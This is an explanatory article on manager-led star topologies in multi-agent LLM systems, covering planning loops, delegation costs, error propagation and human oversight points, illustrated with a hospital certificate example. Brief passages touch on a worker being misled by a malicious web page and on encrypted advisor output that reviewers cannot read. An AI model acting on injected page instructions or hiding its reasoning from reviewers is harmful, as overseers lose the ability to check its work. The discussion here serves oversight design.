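# Star topologies with a manager agent and human oversight in multi-agent LLM systems

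## What a star topology is and where the human enters

In a star topology, one AI agent, the manager, exchanges messages with every other agent in the team, and the others communicate only with it. The manager divides a task into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents and combines the results. It is usually the only agent that communicates with the person who set the task. Other names for the manager are orchestrator, supervisor and lead agent, and workers are also called subagents, specialists or executors. The topology matters for human oversight because most of what the person learns about the team's work, and most of what they tell the team to do, passes through the manager.

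A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An LLM agent is such a model together with software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists tools, communication protocols and memory among the parts of that software. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its settings, such as a web search with a given query or a command to run on a server. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The agent chooses an action from its history so far, α = π(h), the environment returns an observation, o = E(α), and the software adds both to the history before the next step.

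When that history exceeds the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once, the software cuts something out. The manager agent in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) has a limit of 200,000 tokens, so it saves its plan to a separate memory before it starts. A multi-agent system is a set of two or more LLM agents that exchange messages or share memory while they work. An agent that criticises and revises its own output still counts as one agent under Kim and colleagues' definition, because it makes all its decisions in a single loop.

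For example, a hospital's online booking system might rely on a security certificate that expires in a few days. Browsers use this file to confirm that they have reached the hospital's real site, and they will warn patients away once it expires. An administrator gives the job of replacing the certificate to a manager agent with three workers. One worker reads the system's configuration, one writes the change, and one deploys it to the live system. The reading worker never sends anything to the deploying worker, which instead receives the manager's account of what the other two have done.

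### The star as a graph

In a graph of the system, each agent is a point and each channel between two agents is a link. A star with n workers has n links, so the hospital's team has three. In a full mesh, where every agent can message every other, m agents need m(m − 1)/2 links. With one manager and eight workers, the star has 8 links and the full mesh has 36. With sixteen workers, the star has 16 and the full mesh has 136.

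| Nine agents arranged as | Links | Longest route between two agents | Most links at any one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 8 | 2 links | 8 (the manager) |
| Chain | 8 | 8 links | 2 |
| Full mesh | 36 | 1 link | 8 (every agent) |
| Tree of managers (one at the top, two below it, six workers) | 8 | 4 links | 4 (each lower manager) |

Only the mesh differs from the other topologies in its number of links. The star, the chain and the tree differ in how far a message travels and how much traffic meets at one point. A chain suits work that moves through fixed stages, and *ST-EVO* (2026) gives MetaGPT and ChatDev, two early multi-agent systems, as examples. A tree divides the reading among several agents. One of the set-ups in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) places fifteen agents in layers of eight, four, two and one, so each agent above the bottom layer combines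 two answers, while the hub of a fifteen-agent star would combine fourteen. However, a finding from the bottom layer of the tree goes through three rounds of combining before it becomes part of the final answer.

Published papers use these labels more loosely than these drawings do. The chain in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* gives each agent the answers of all the agents before it, so a chain of nine agents would have 36 one-way links, as many as a full mesh. The "independent" design that Kim and colleagues tested is shaped like a star because every agent sends its output to one aggregator, but the aggregator only joins the outputs and assigns no tasks. A manager needs authority over the other agents as well as the central position. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines centralized orchestration by one orchestrator keeping decision authority over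 the whole collaboration.

Many real systems also add links between workers. *Topology Matters* (2025) distinguishes a pure star, in which all traffic between the outer agents goes through the hub, from a "star-ring", in which neighbours on the rim also have direct links. Shared files can have a similar effect without an extra message channel. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, in which a manager directs the team but all the agents share a workspace on the user's machine. If the hospital's writing worker saves its change to a folder that the deploying worker can open, the manager is no longer the only route between them.

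The pattern is recent. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source framework for building teams of agents, with a ready-made user proxy (the component that represents the human inside the team). In one of its applications, an early star, a "Commander" agent took a user's question about a supply chain, worked with a "Writer" and a "Safeguard", and returned the answer. AutoGen's group chat was not a star, because its manager broadcast each message to every agent. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used the same framework for a general-purpose team in which an Orchestrator directs four workers that browse the web, handle files, write code and run it. In June 2025 Anthropic described the manager-led team behind the Research feature of its Claude assistant. Magentic-UI followed in July, adapting the Magentic-One team to include the human again. *MechMath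 Agent Team* (2026) applies an orchestrator-led design to research in mathematics.

### Why builders choose a star

A star lets a team keep its plan in one place. The Orchestrator in Magentic-One keeps a "task ledger" of facts, guesses and planned steps, and a second ledger of progress that it updates as it assigns work. The ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* lists each task's identifier, description, owner and status, and automated tools check that every pending task has an owner. These ledgers are meant to keep the state of the work out of the agents' long conversations, where a model can lose track of it. For the hospital, such a record would show that one worker has read the configuration, another has drafted the change, and deployment has not begun.

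A star also gives the team one place to check results. In the supply-chain application that Wu and colleagues built, the Commander passes the Writer's code to the Safeguard and runs it only if the Safeguard clears it. They compared this team with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. Splitting the jobs raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code, which combines the share of unsafe code caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are now old. The study also didn't compare the star with another topology, so it is better evidence for separating the checker from the writer than for the star itself.

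A star also gives the person a single contact, the manager. In Magentic-UI, the manager asks the clarifying questions, presents the plan and delivers the final answer. The hospital's administrator would likewise follow one conversation instead of four.

Some reasons for using a star topology have little to do with oversight. Fourney and colleagues point out that a developer can add or remove a worker without altering the others, and that the manager's choice is easier because it picks among a few workers, each with a broad skill, and leaves the dozens of possible clicks and commands to them. Anthropic chose the design because each worker has its own context window, so several workers in parallel can process more material than one model could hold and return only the important parts to the manager. This is expensive, since in Anthropic's 2025 data multi-agent systems used about 15 times as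 many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many.

The matching weakness is that everything depends on the manager. Reid and colleagues warn that if the manager splits the task badly or picks the wrong worker, all later work suffers, because workers generally can't see the whole task. Suppose the hospital's reading worker reports that the booking system runs on two servers, but the manager's instruction to the deploying worker mentions only one. The deploying worker updates the certificate on that server and reports success. It can't tell that the instruction left out a server, and when the old certificate on the other server expires, some patients will get a browser warning. The manager can also delay the team. As of 2025, Anthropic's manager waited for each group of workers to finish before continuing, so one slow search could block everything.

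*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this dependence. The experiment replaced selected agents' answers with prepared biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed, across five topologies and three prediction tasks (a person's income, reoffending and readmission to hospital). In the star, a biased answer had larger effects when it came from the centre than when it came from the edge. Decisions generally changed more in chains and cycles than in the star. All the agents had the same task and initial information, so the experiment tested the effect of position in the network, but not the further power a manager has when it alone decides what each worker is told.

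### Where a person can act

A system with a human in the loop waits for that person's decision before it goes on, while a system with a human on the loop runs as the person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution, and the human on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can redirect or stop it. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the human has a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two steps.

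The difference shows when the person does nothing. If the deploying worker must wait for the administrator's approval and the administrator is away, the booking system stays as it is and the certificate expires in a few days. If deployment starts in ten minutes unless the administrator objects, an unreviewed change goes onto a live hospital system. Neither default is always safe. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine. Baum and Laux add that effective oversight requires information, ability and authority as well as the right position.

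*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, where the person must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise an action, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. With AI agents, one person often has all three roles and is also the user. For example, an administrator who wants a certificate replaced today must also judge whether the replacement is safe.

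A person can act at four moments, and Magentic-UI has a mechanism for each:

- Before the work, the person can review the plan. Magentic-UI shows its plan as an editable list of steps and does not start until the user accepts it. The administrator could add a step that saves a copy of the old certificate, or move the deployment to the middle of the night. Rules that a person sets in advance, such as a list of servers that the team may touch, also belong to this moment.
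- During the work, the person can pause the team, correct it or take over a step. The manager can also send the person a question through the user proxy, for instance when the reading worker finds two certificates and the task mentions one.
- Before a single action, the person can approve or refuse that action while an approval gate (the software step that holds it) keeps it from running.
- After the work, the person can check the result against the record of what the agents did. Baum and Laux note that a review at this point can change only what the system does in future, unless the output has yet to take effect.

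How much each moment for human intervention matters depends on which steps a person can undo. Mozannar and colleagues have developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, clicking a button may be, and uploading a file always is. In the hospital's case, reading the configuration changes nothing, and the administrator can delete a drafted change without consequence. The administrator can also undo a deployment if someone kept a copy of the old certificate and its private key (the secret file that goes with it), but may not be able to otherwise. Even that backup stops being useful once the old certificate expires, because browsers will reject it. Cancelling the old certificate with its issuer is permanent, and so is the loss of appointments that patients couldn't book while the site was down.

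## How the manager divides and assigns the work

A manager agent turns one request into written assignments for its workers and revises them as results come back. Magentic-UI, a version of Magentic-One that adds the user to the team, is a good example because Mozannar and colleagues published its whole planning and execution procedure. In tests without the user, Magentic-UI did about as well as Magentic-One on GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that call for web searches. Magentic-One answered 38% of the GAIA test questions, while the best entry on the public leaderboard in July 2025 answered 80%.

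### The plan and the loop

The manager in Magentic-UI has a planning mode and an execution mode. In planning mode it first judges whether the request is clear, and asks the user a question if it is not. It then writes a plan, and it can search the web or look up plans from earlier tasks as it does so. A plan is an ordered list of steps, each with three parts:

PlanStep = (agent name, title, details)

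For the hospital's expiring certificate, the manager might write:

1. Reading worker. Find the certificate. Read the booking system's configuration and report where the server keeps the certificate file.
2. Writing worker. Draft the change. Write the new configuration for that server.
3. Deploying worker. Install the certificate. Apply the change to the live server and confirm that the site loads.

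The steps are ordinary sentences, so the administrator and the manager can work from the same text. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan written as a Python program would be far more flexible but harder for users to understand. A plain list can't express an instruction such as "repeat steps 2 and 3 for every server you find".

Once the user has made any edits and accepted the plan, the manager switches to execution mode. It keeps a counter, i, for the current step out of n, and repeats the following round:

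1. The manager writes a progress ledger, which is a short structured record based on the task, the plan and the current step. It records whether the team needs a new plan, whether the current step is complete, and which agent should do what next.
2. If the team needs a new plan, the manager goes back to planning mode. It drafts the plan from the task, the steps so far and the ledger, and asks the user to approve it. No worker receives an instruction in that round.
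3. If the plan still holds and the current step is complete, the manager adds 1 to i. When i is greater than n, it writes the final answer and stops.
4. If steps remain, the manager sends the instruction in the ledger to the agent named there.

The manager writes the ledger only once per round, so when a step has just finished, that round's ledger must also contain the instruction for the next step. The published pseudocode starts the counter i at 0 but numbers the steps from 1; starting i at 1 makes the two agree.

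Suppose the administrator accepts the hospital's plan. In the first round the manager instructs the reading worker, which reports that two servers use the certificate and that the second keeps it in a different format. The ledgers for the first two rounds might look like this:

| Entry in the ledger | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team need a new plan? | No | Yes, the plan covers one server and there are two |
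| Is the current step complete? | No, work has not started | Has no effect in this round |
| Which agent acts next? | The reading worker | Has no effect in this round |
| What is the instruction? | Find where the certificate file is and report back | Has no effect in this round |

In round 2 the manager proposes a plan with separate drafting and deployment steps for each server, and the administrator approves it. In round 3 the manager marks the reading step complete and instructs the writing worker.

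The algorithm has no separate rule that compares a worker's report with the plan, so the manager replans only if the model that writes the ledger detects the mismatch. If the manager had written "no" in round 2, the writing worker would have prepared a change for one server. The administrator wouldn't have seen a revised plan, because the loop returns to plan approval only when the manager replans.

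One round of the manager's loop may cover many actions by a worker. In Magentic-UI, the browsing worker can take several actions on a single instruction, and the coding worker can rewrite failing code up to three times.

After a task ends, the user can have Magentic-UI write a reusable plan from the record of the task. When the hospital's new certificate expires, a team using a saved plan that lists both servers would know about both from the start.

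### Choosing a worker and writing the assignment

Each agent in Magentic-UI has a name and a written description of its abilities, the actions it can take and how it should behave. The manager uses these descriptions to pick an agent for a step. The user also has a description, with an instruction to try the other agents before asking the user for help. Changing one sentence in a description can therefore change who does the work. If the descriptions of the hospital's reading and deploying workers both included "can inspect servers", the manager might give a read-only job to the worker that can change the live system.

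Not every system gives the manager these descriptions. Abrams (2026), in *Coordinator pattern*, built a team with Anthropic's developer tools in which the manager gets all its information about the workers, even their names, from the instructions the developer wrote for it. No software checks that this information is accurate. If the hospital's developer stopped the deploying worker from restarting servers but didn't update the manager's instructions, the manager would keep assigning restarts to it.

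The wording of the assignment matters as much as the choice of worker. Anthropic concluded from its research system that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Early versions of the manager sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one worker investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

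In a good assignment, the manager would ask the hospital's reading worker for every server that uses the booking site's certificate, with the location of the certificate file and its expiry date. The manager would restrict the worker to configuration files on the servers in the administrator's list and forbid any changes. It would also ask for one row per server and a separate list of servers that the worker couldn't open. Without the separate list, the report might omit a server that refused the connection. Abrams similarly requires workers who find no definite answer to report what they did find and what remains uncertain.

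A sample instruction from OpenAI for its GPT-6 Astra model has most of the same parts. The manager must assign each of two software releases to a separate worker. Each worker must use only its release's notes to extract the changes customers will see and the steps they must take. The manager must wait for both results, then combine them without inventing missing details. A separate setting allows at most two workers to run at once.

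Anthropic also had to tell its manager how much effort to spend on a question, because early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query. It later suggested one worker with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research. The software developer Willison (2026) instead assigns work by type. In one of his projects, the main model hands most coding to a cheaper model with a self-contained assignment and reviews the result. The main model itself handles design, auditing and anything else that depends on judgement.

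The assignment has to be complete because the worker may have little other information. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes a system in which each agent has its own conversation history, so a worker doesn't see what the user told the manager or what the other workers reported unless the manager passes it on. If the administrator said that the booking site must stay up during clinic hours, the deploying worker learns this only from its assignment. The histories persist, so the manager can send the same worker a follow-up without explaining the job again.

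This separation covers conversations but not files or access rights. All the agents in that system share a file system and stored credentials, so a developer who wants to stop the hospital's reading worker from changing anything also has to restrict its tools. Abrams does this by giving workers only web search and page retrieval, and the manager only tools for directing workers. The workers read untrusted web pages, and a worker misled by a malicious page can do less harm if it can only search, read and report.

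### Calling a worker or handing over the conversation

In a star, the manager uses a worker much as it would use a tool. It sends a request, the worker does the job and reports back, and control returns to the manager. OpenAI describes its version as a root agent that creates workers, can send them more information, waits for their results and writes the final answer.

The alternative is a handover, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. The second agent deals with the user directly, and the first gets control back only if the second returns it. This suits a help desk, where the billing agent should handle a billing question from start to finish, but the certificate job needs several workers in a fixed order. After a handover to the deploying worker, the administrator could get first-hand answers from that worker. However, the team would no longer be a star, and the manager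 would no longer be following the plan and might not learn that the second server still had the old certificate.

A manager can also organise the work by writing a program that runs many agents in the background and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* calls this a dynamic workflow. The code sets the order of the work, so an administrator who can read code could check that order before the program runs.

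### Parallel work and dependencies

Magentic-UI's loop instructs one agent per round, so its steps run one after another even when they are independent. To run steps at the same time, the manager needs a record of which ones depend on others. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) represents a job as a graph in which each point is a task and each arrow shows that one task must wait for another. A task is ready once everything it depends on is finished.

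Suppose reading each of the hospital's two servers takes 10 minutes, drafting the changes takes 15 and deployment takes 5. The job takes 40 minutes if the steps are done in sequence, and 30 if two workers read the servers at the same time. More workers can't shorten it below 30, because drafting must wait for the reading and deployment must wait for the drafting.

Research questions often split more easily than this. Anthropic's 2025 manager started three to five workers at once, and each worker used three or more tools at a time. Together these changes cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the workers in a group couldn't coordinate, and the manager couldn't redirect them while they worked. If one of the hospital's readers discovered that both servers take their certificate from the same shared store, the other would keep reading needlessly. Anthropic considered most coding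 tasks a poor fit for this approach in 2025 because they have fewer truly independent parts.

A wrong dependency can also do damage. If the manager doesn't record that deployment depends on drafting, the deploying worker may install an unfinished file. Masters and colleagues' simulator rejects circular dependencies, where two tasks each wait for the other, but such a check can't detect a dependency that the manager left out.

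### What delegation gains and what it costs

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that on its internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as manager and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the companies among the workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

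Anthropic's multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. When Anthropic analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation. Much of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work. Separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal token use, and the published figure is not based on one.

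In 2026 Anthropic began recommending delegation to save money by pairing an expensive manager with cheaper workers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* (July 2026), Claude Fable 5 managing Claude Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a blog post by Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Claude, gives the underlying figures. The team answered 86.8% of the problems correctly at $18.53 per problem, and Fable 5 alone answered 90.8% at $40.56 per problem.

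The effect of delegation depends on how much there is to read. Each problem in the full test required reading about 31 million tokens. Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, also tried an easier subset that required about 370,000. According to Claude Fast, delegation on this subset raised the cost by 60% and did not improve performance.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the manager writes an assignment of 2,000 tokens and the worker returns a report of the same length. Claude Fast puts the cost of this exchange at $0.144, based on Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens and Sonnet 5's introductory prices of $2 and $10. Each million tokens that the worker reads in the manager's place saves $8, so delegation saves money only if the worker reads more than about 18,000 tokens.

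Prices have changed since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 and $40, and Sonnet 5's introductory price was due to rise to $3 and $15 after August. At those prices the exchange costs $0.132 and each million tokens saves $5, so the break-even point rises to about 26,000 tokens. Both estimates ignore the discount for text that a model has already processed, but they suggest that the cost ratio is less favourable to delegation now than it was in July. The hospital's configuration files might well fall below the break-even point, in which case cost would be no reason to use a team.

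Abrams compared a team to a single agent on a smaller scale. The task was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, with every fact checked against the official pages. The team, Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers, was about 2.5 times cheaper and 3 times faster than Fable 5 alone when both checked facts to the same strict standard. Without that standard, the single agent read less and cost less than the team. Splitting the work into more and narrower assignments made the team more expensive, because each new worker has a fixed set-up cost.

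In the same experiment, the manager made an error that no worker was in a position to catch. It wrote the list of ten parks from memory and put Kings Canyon in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains, so the workers checked the fees and rules for the wrong park. The single agent made the same mistake, so the star didn't cause it. But the example shows that careful work on every subtask can't repair a bad division of the task. Abrams's remedy is to assign one more worker to check the premise. At the hospital, that worker would confirm the list of servers before any other worker relies on it.

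### When the worker consults the stronger model

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reverses the usual roles. The cheaper model does the whole task and requests guidance from a stronger one when it meets a decision it can't resolve. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 advising about once per task, reached about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance at 63% of the cost. That result comes from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, so it can't be compared with the BrowseComp figure to decide which arrangement is better.

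The two arrangements also give the stronger model different information. A manager receives condensed reports from its workers. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains that the advisor receives the worker's full transcript, including its instructions and tool results. The worker decides when to consult the advisor but adds no summary. The advisor has no tools and returns only advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens of text. With some advisor models, including Claude Opus 5, the developer's software receives that advice only in encrypted form, so someone who reviews the record later can see that the worker received advice but can't read it.

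Claude Fast also describes Martin's test of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 on an optimisation task called Parameter Golf. Together, the two models achieved about 90% of Fable 5's solo improvement at about 34% of the token cost. Most of the benefit came from Fable 5's checks during the work. Its initial ranking of the options was negatively correlated with what worked. This is one engineer's result on one task, but it favours a manager that revises its plan over one that makes all its decisions at the start.

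### How well manager agents manage

Masters and colleagues ran the broadest test of management, using a simulator with 20 workflows, such as launching an airline route, applying for a banking licence and negotiating a contract. The manager, running on GPT-5, directed AI workers and simulated human workers, some of whom joined or left partway through. In some workflows the client also changed priorities during the job. The manager could take up to 100 actions, such as splitting a task, assigning it, adding a dependency or sending a message.

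Masters and colleagues ran each workflow five times with each of three managers. One could take only actions that the software picked at random, although the model still filled in the details. Another reasoned step by step and chose each action freely. The last assigned every task to the most suitable worker at the start and did nothing more. Two of the five measures show the main trade-off, on a scale from 0 to 1:

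| Manager | Goal achievement | Adherence to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Goal achievement is the weighted share of a workflow's 10 to 25 deliverables that the team produces. A language model does most of the grading. The score for adherence to constraints falls each time the team breaks a soft rule and drops to zero if it breaks a hard one. The other measures are fit with the client's preferences, communication with the client and completion time.

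The manager that never intervened after the start achieved the most goals. It was also much faster than the step-by-step manager in 16 of the 20 workflows, by 82.9 simulated hours in the marketing campaign. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can sometimes do harm. The step-by-step manager got about 80% of its tasks finished but earned less than a third of the available points, so the many finished tasks did not produce the deliverables the client wanted. The limit of 100 actions may also have lowered its score, since it spent some of them reorganising the work. Goal achievement varied widely between workflows, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for both managers.

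The ranking changed with the type of work. In workflows with many practical actions, such as product launches, assigning everything at the start scored 0.373 higher on goals. In workflows built around documents and audits, the step-by-step manager followed constraints better, at 0.579 against 0.419. The certificate job is closer to the second group, because a missed server or a deployment during clinic hours would do more harm than a slow finish. A manager that assigned everything at the start also could not have revised the plan when the second server turned up.

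Masters and colleagues repeated the test of the step-by-step manager with the older GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-5. GPT-5 split tasks 217 times, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1, and added 234 dependencies, compared with 9. GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages. GPT-5 achieved more goals, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on this measure in its best workflows. The two models did about equally well at following constraints, meeting client preferences and keeping the client informed.

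Stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of what a manager can do at the end of 2026. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's documentation, reports that a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 reached 93.3% on BrowseComp. In the best set-up Anthropic tested, workers run asynchronously, so the manager can keep working instead of having to wait for them, as it did in the 2025 research system. In OpenAI's current tools, the root agent creates and coordinates workers, so a developer no longer has to program a loop like Magentic-UI's. A high BrowseComp score is good evidence that newer managers can divide up a search. But BrowseComp checks only whether the final answer is correct, so it gives little information about how well they handle constraints and client communication, on which GPT-5 had barely improved.

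## How results are combined and which errors survive

The manager combines the workers' reports into one result. It may merge parts, choose among competing answers or write a summary, and its chance of noticing a mistake depends on the method.

A manager merges when each worker has produced a different piece. At the hospital, it might merge the drafted changes for the two servers into one deployment. It can check that nothing is missing and that the pieces fit together, for example that both drafts name the same new certificate. It can also examine the work itself, which matters because a worker can be wrong about what it has done. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which the worker ends each attempt with a status such as "done" or "blocked", and a separate mechanism tests the output regardless of that status. Before accepting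 the deploying worker's report, the hospital's manager could likewise have a worker load the booking site and read the certificate's expiry date.

When several workers answer the same question, the manager chooses among their answers. It can take a majority vote or compare the workers' reasoning and judge which answer is better supported. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) favours examining the reasoning, because the correct answer can then be chosen even when most workers make the same mistake.

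A manager summarises reports that are too long to pass on. This step is the hardest to check afterwards because the summary replaces the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a lead agent's inaccurate summary can erase correct findings made by the agents below it. If the hospital's manager shortens "found two servers, could not open the second" to "found two servers", later workers have no reason to check the second server again.

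### The chance that the whole job fails

Suppose a job has n subtasks and fails if any one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the manager catches and repairs a share d of the errors. An error then survives in a given subtask with probability p(1 − d). All n subtasks are right with probability (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, so the whole job fails with probability

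1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

The hospital's job has eight subtasks if a worker has to find the certificate, back it up, draft the change and install it on each of the two servers. If each subtask has a 5% chance of error, the job fails about 34% of the time when nobody checks. If the manager catches three quarters of the errors, the job fails about 10% of the time.

The manager's plan can also contain an error that ruins the job, such as a missing server. If the chance of such an error is m, the probability of failure becomes 1 − (1 − m)(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. With m at 5%, the hospital's probability of failure rises from 10% to about 14%.

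| Share of worker errors the manager catches | Failure from worker errors alone | Failure with a 5% chance of a wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 37% |
| Half | 18% | 22% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 14% |
| All | 0% | 5% |

A manager that catches every worker error still fails 5% of the time. It checks each worker's result against the assignment, which comes from the plan. If the plan leaves out the second server, the work on the first can pass every check. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the plan with an outside source, as Abrams did by assigning a worker to check the premise. A person reviewing the plan can also catch it if they know which servers exist.

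The formula overstates the share of jobs that fail when errors have a common cause, because such errors tend to fall in the same jobs. If the eight subtasks are always either all right or all wrong, an unchecked job fails only 5% of the time. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the manager rejects correct work. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) bases a theorem about error amplification on the same idea, a hub that detects some of its workers' errors, but compares the theorem's predictions with published benchmarks only qualitatively.

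### How often managers act on the evidence

The benefit of a manager depends heavily on d, and the evidence suggests that managers often miss errors they could have caught. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, many of them from Magentic-One and other teams with a manager. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the job failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

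In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information or decision. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the team would have repeated if someone had restored an earlier state. A language model did the annotation. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often managers catch errors and go on to succeed, which is needed to estimate d.

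*ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested newer managers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on long jobs with text, images and audio. Almost no model got every round of a scenario right. Some managers accepted a plausible but wrong transcript when they could have sent the original recording or image to a specialist worker. Others kept using a fact after an update had changed it. The hospital's manager would make a similar mistake if it relied on last year's list of servers when a worker could read the current configuration.

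Verification failures seem to be characteristic of centralized systems. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found a strong association between topology and failure type (χ² = 409.9). Verification failures were more common than expected in centralized systems, while layered pipelines more often lost information along the way. The comparison doesn't show that topology caused the difference, since developers use different designs for different tasks.

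### When the workers share an error

A vote reduces error only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for this. If the votes of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine workers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent voters, and no number of extra workers can raise that above 2.

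Workers in a star often run on the same model and get their information from the same manager, so their errors are plausibly highly correlated. Reid and colleagues call the problem of sharing a model "monoculture collapse". Using different models doesn't remove the correlation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

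*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that when agents share errors, adding more voters cannot reduce a majority vote's error rate below a certain level. The study used 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the number of required approvals according to the harm from each kind of error, while allowing for shared errors, reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. For the hospital, where a bad deployment does more harm than a short delay, such a rule might require more than a bare majority of workers to approve the draft.

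A manager may also have a stronger checker that it can't afford to use every time. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated which votes it should check. In their model, nine workers each vote yes or no and are normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, misleading evidence affects all of them and their error rate jumps. The checker is wrong 2% of the time. The intuitive rule is to check close votes, and the table compares it with checking the same number of cases at random:

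| Worker error rate when the evidence misleads | No checks | Close votes checked | Random votes checked | Most valuable votes checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

The figures are the share of final verdicts that are wrong when about a quarter of cases are checked. At 80%, close votes are the best ones to check. At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, and the best rule checks unanimous votes first.

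The reversal occurs because unanimous votes are more likely when the evidence is misleading. Under normal conditions, nine workers are almost never all wrong, and all nine are right about 13% of the time. When misleading evidence makes each of them wrong with probability 0.9, all nine are wrong about 39% of the time. Misleading evidence is less common than normal conditions, but unanimous wrong votes still make up 24% of all unanimous votes. If nine workers at the hospital approved a draft after reading the same outdated list of servers, their agreement would be weak evidence that the draft was complete.

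The checker also needs evidence of its own. Krishnamaneni and Kurni assumed that, in misleading cases, workers are wrong 80% of the time and the checker is always wrong. Under these assumptions, checking every vote produced slightly more errors (11.80%) than checking none. These are exact calculations on invented votes, so a developer would need labelled cases from a real system to find out which of the two regimes applies to that system.

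### What summaries lose and what they protect

Workers also act as a filter between the evidence and the manager. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models what the filter costs. Suppose a task produces N findings, and an agent with b items in front of it keeps any one of them with probability Cb^(−δ). The constant C is the chance of keeping an item that has no competition, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as items accumulate. With k layers of agents, the expected number of findings that reach the top is

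Y = Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N^(1−δ)

where μ is the chance that an agent understands its assignment as intended. A single agent has k = 1, and a manager with one layer of workers has k = 2. The last factor is the same for every arrangement, so dividing the work never increases the number of findings that survive. Each extra layer multiplies it by Cμ.

He estimated the constants C = 0.571, δ = 0.34 and μ = 0.939 from public records of agents at work. With these values, a system with an extra layer keeps about 54% of what a single agent would keep. Given 100 findings, the single agent would include about 12 in its answer, and the star would include about 6.

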